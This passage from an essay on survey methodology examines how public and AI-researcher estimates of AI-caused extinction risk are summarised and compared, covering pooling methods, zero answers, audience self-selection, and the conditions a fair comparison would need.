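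Extremizing would considerably widen the relative gap between the public's estimate and the researchers'. One simple version squares the odds, which lowers the public's 15% to 3% and the researchers' 5% to 0.28%. The ratio between them rises from 3 to about 11, even though no one's opinion has changed. The procedure assumes that each person holds a separate piece of evidence about the outcome, which seems wrong for a public whose members mostly heard about the risk from the same news stories.

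A more basic reason not to apply these methods to public polls is that the methods are designed to produce the best forecast of an event, while a poll is meant to describe what people think. Forecasters test the methods on questions whose answers eventually become known. Polling a random sample of adults would be an odd way to get the best forecast of extinction.

Zeros cause the most trouble in practice. A sample that contains both a 0 and a 100 has no geometric mean of odds at all, and in any other sample a single 0 makes the result 0 unless the analyst replaces it. The replacement matters far more for this average than for the other summaries:

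| Summary of the ten answers | If 0 means 0.5% | If 0 means 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.8% | 22.7% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 17.2% | 17.1% |
| Median | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| Share answering 10% or more | 50% | 50% |

Dropping the two zeros, as analysts sometimes do, gives a geometric mean of 15.6%, nearly ten times the lowest figure in the table.

The effect grows with the share of people who answer 0. If that share is *z*, cutting the replacement value to a tenth divides the pooled odds by 10 to the power *z*. The next table shows what happens to the pooled odds in several groups when the analyst uses 0.0001% instead of 0.5%:

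| Group | Share answering 0 | Pooled odds fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, extinction from AI | 4% | 1.4 |
| American adults, June 2023, extinction from AI | 13% | 3.0 |
| The ten invented answers | 20% | 5.5 |
| Americans in 2018, extinction from any cause within 50 years | 34% | 18 |

A method that is tolerable for the tournament's forecasters is therefore nearly useless for the public. Comparing the two groups' figures would also be biased, because handling zeros the same way lowers the public's figure much more than the forecasters'.

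The choice of summary statistic also makes a large difference for forecasters' estimates. Grilo excluded the seven forecasts of zero, six of which came from superforecasters, and summarised the other forecasts of extinction from AI as yearly risks. The mean was 0.12%, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%. If constant, these yearly risks would amount to about 9%, 1% and 0.4% by 2100. The public's median of 2% is lower than the first of these totals and higher than the other two.

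### Shares and quartiles

A simpler option, which needs no average, is to compare the share of each group that gave at least a certain probability. Among the researchers, 47% answered 10% or more in the general version and 41% did so in the 100-year version. In the June 2023 poll, the share answering 10% or more must be at least half, since half of adults gave about 15% or more, and at most 87%, since 13% would answer 0. By this measure, the public seems somewhat more worried than the researchers, though perhaps not by much.

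Shares are easy to understand and don't depend on what people mean by 0, but they do depend on the threshold. The wording matters at a threshold of 10% because that is one of the most common answers. In the invented sample, half answered "10% or more", but only 40% answered "more than 10%". At high thresholds, careless answers can make up much of the share because few people really hold such views. A single threshold also doesn't show whether a group's worried members answered 10 or 90.

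The quartiles, together with the shares of people who answered exactly 0% and exactly 50%, describe a group much more fully than a single number does. In the invented sample, the quartiles are 1%, 7.5% and 50%, and a fifth of people answered 0% and another fifth 50%. These figures show that the group includes dismissive people, worried people and possibly some who had no idea. The researchers' median is 5% and their other quartiles are probably 1% and 20%, which suggests they are divided over whether the risk is negligible.

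Five numbers for each group are too many for a headline, and they don't yield a single ratio. Quartiles can also jump between round numbers, as medians do. The bigger obstacle is that the June 2023 report gives the public's median and the share who answered 0, but not the quartiles or the share who answered 50.

### Percentages as expressions of worry

Some critics would reject all of these summaries because, in their view, the answers aren't probabilities. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, such as making conversation, getting attention or building a reputation. A survey respondent has little reputation to build, but she may well use a percentage to show how she feels,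 since "fifteen per cent" can mean "I'm an optimist, but I take this seriously".

The public's median estimate for extinction from AI fell 600,000-fold when the format and the examples changed, which is good evidence that people were not reporting probabilities they already held. But their ranking of dangers hardly changed. A cautious reader could therefore use the percentages only to compare risks, or to compare people who answered the same question at the same time.

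But the argument applies to experts too. Hinton was talking about everyone, including himself. Researchers' answers also cluster at round numbers, and their average depends on how the question is posed. A writer who treats the public's 15% as a mood but the researchers' 5% as a measurement needs evidence that the researchers' answers are much less affected by these problems. So far the evidence is only indirect, such as a tournament employee's guess that experts with settled views were less sensitive to the format. The public's estimates do carry some information, since people who gave higher estimates of extinction in the April 2023 poll tended to worry more about AI.

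Anyone persuaded by the sceptics can avoid percentages and ask the public and experts the same question in words. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A pollster could put that question to the public unchanged and compare what the two groups want done, which may be what many readers of extinction percentages are trying to find out.

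### A Harvard audience beside AI researchers

Kestin and Soares compare the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 with the researchers surveyed in 2023. They give both a mean and a median for each group, which is better practice than most, but the size of the gap still depends on which is used. Before the talk, the audience's median was 50% (counting the 40–60% range as its midpoint), ten times the researchers' median, while its mean of 50.5% was only 3.1 times the researchers' mean.

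The answer format explains part of that contrast. The audience chose one of seven ranges, while the researchers typed a number. If the researchers had used the same list, their median of exactly 5% would have fallen in the 5–20% range, which has a midpoint of 12.5%, and the ratio of the medians would have been 4 instead of 10. If slightly more of them had answered below 5%, their median would have fallen in the lowest range, which has a midpoint of 2.5%, and the ratio would have been 20.

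The ranges affect the mean less. None is more than 20 points wide, so no one's true figure can be more than 10 points from the midpoint that Kestin and Soares used. The audience's mean was therefore at least 40.5%, still 2.5 times the researchers' mean.

But a list of ranges can also influence what people choose. About three quarters of the researchers probably answered 20% or less, but only two of the list's seven options cover such answers. The 40–60% range, in the middle of the list, is labeled "roughly a coin flip". Unlike the researchers, the audience also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

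Self-selection is probably the most important difference. About 180 people came to hear Soares argue that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and the main analysis covers the 89 who completed both surveys. The paper reports that 93% of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction before the talk, compared with 70% of American voters asked about the same wording in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who took a student survey in 2024.

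Knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to have set the audience apart. Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about it gave similar estimates to people who had heard little. The audience included ten self-described experts, and the researchers who answered in 2023 were experts too. The gap between 50% and 5% therefore reflects who goes to such a talk more than how the public differs from specialists.

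An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 10% of a town puts the risk at 70% and everyone else puts it at 10%. The town's mean is 16% and its median is 10%. If the worried people are ten times as likely as everyone else to attend a talk on the subject, they make up 53% of the audience. The audience's mean is then 42% and its median is 70%. Using the median doesn't prevent the distortion, because once the worried group makes up more than half of the audience, the median equals that group's estimate.

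### The same questions for the public and experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids several of these problems because experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions at the same time. Its 339 experts come from industry, academia and policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth wave, the public's median estimate of the chance of a harm event by 2050 (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) was 35%, compared with 62% for the experts and 70% for the superforecasters.

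In this comparison the public is less worried than the experts, by about as much as it is more worried about extinction. The experts' odds of a harm event (62 to 38) are three times the public's (35 to 65). In 2023, the public's median odds of extinction were a little over three times the researchers'. Odds are fairer than percentages here because a figure of 62% cannot double.

The public may simply have different views about moderate and extreme harms. A person may doubt that AI will cause a large accident soon and still fear what it could do by 2100. The public may also expect slower progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute could test that, since its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an earlier wave in which the same three groups said when they expect artificial general intelligence.

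A third possibility is that unsure people shade their answers towards the middle, as in Enke and Graeber's experiments. This would raise the public's figure for an unlikely event and lower it for a likely one. Shading towards 50% could not by itself turn 62% into 35%, so the answers would have to move towards a lower number. If people started from the experts' figures of 5% and 62% and moved about two thirds of the way towards 20%, they would answer about 15% and 35%, close to the observed medians. This shows only that the explanation is possible, because the target and the size of the move can always be adjusted to fit two results, and testing it would take a third question with a known public median.

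The same wave asked about an AI-caused catastrophe, which would be the obvious question to compare with polls on extinction. Neither of the institute's summaries gives the public's median for it. The experts' medians depend on the date and on how fast they were told to assume that AI would progress:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
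| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The public's median for an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2050 is missing, but the harm question implies that it should be at most 35%. Such a catastrophe would also kill more than 50 people, so anyone who answers consistently must give it a probability no higher than the one they gave the harm event. The experts' median is 2%, so this limit doesn't show whether the public is far more worried than the experts or less worried.

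"Catastrophe" here means that more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people at today's population, dies within five years. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median by 2100 was 12% for such a catastrophe and 3% for extinction, and the superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. The familiar ratio of 3 compares the public's 15% for extinction with the panel's 5% for catastrophe, which are figures for different events. If the panel's experts, like the tournament's, considered catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, their median for extinction would be a little over 1%, and the public's figure would be about 12 times as high.

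Other studies use the word even more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes even if society takes practical steps against them. Environmental harm and inequality and unemployment are among the five. The Forecasting Research Institute introduces its dashboard by contrasting an estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, with its experts' median of 2% for catastrophe by 2050. Extinction is the more extreme event, and the comparison also sets one person's estimate against a group's median.

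### Conditions for a fair comparison

Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, made experts' predictions testable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline. Waiting for the outcome is no use when the prediction is human extinction, but the same two steps make answers comparable. The public and the experts should estimate the same event by the same date, and answer in the same format with the same examples and assumptions. The writer should then use the same statistic for both groups and show how widely each group's answers are spread.

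No published comparison meets all of these conditions:

| Groups compared | Event and date | Format | Statistics for both groups | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults and AI researchers, 2023 | Different | Percentages | Mean and median | Interquartile range for researchers, share at 0 for the public |
| Public survey and 2022 tournament | Same | Percentages | Median | Partial |
| Harvard audience and AI researchers | Same, apart from the "unimpeded" clause | Ranges against typed numbers | Mean and median | Not comparable |
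| Public and experts in the panel's ninth wave | Same, but not extinction | Same question | Median | Not in the summary |

The 2022 tournament comes closest to providing comparable public and expert estimates of extinction risk. However, its public sample consisted of graduates, and its experts put far more effort into their answers. A fair comparison would also have to match the two groups on effort, or at least mention the difference.

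Even a perfectly matched comparison would show only how far the public and the experts differ, not that the public is wrong by that amount. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts, it found that participants had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters, who gave the lowest estimates of extinction, had underestimated it most.

Of the 2023 figures, the public median and the expert median are the best single pair to report, provided the writer says what each group estimated. A newspaper could print: "Half of American adults put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at about 15% or more. Half of AI researchers put the chance of a broader outcome, which includes extinction and has no deadline, at 5% or more. Some people in both groups gave much higher figures, and others gave zero or close to it."
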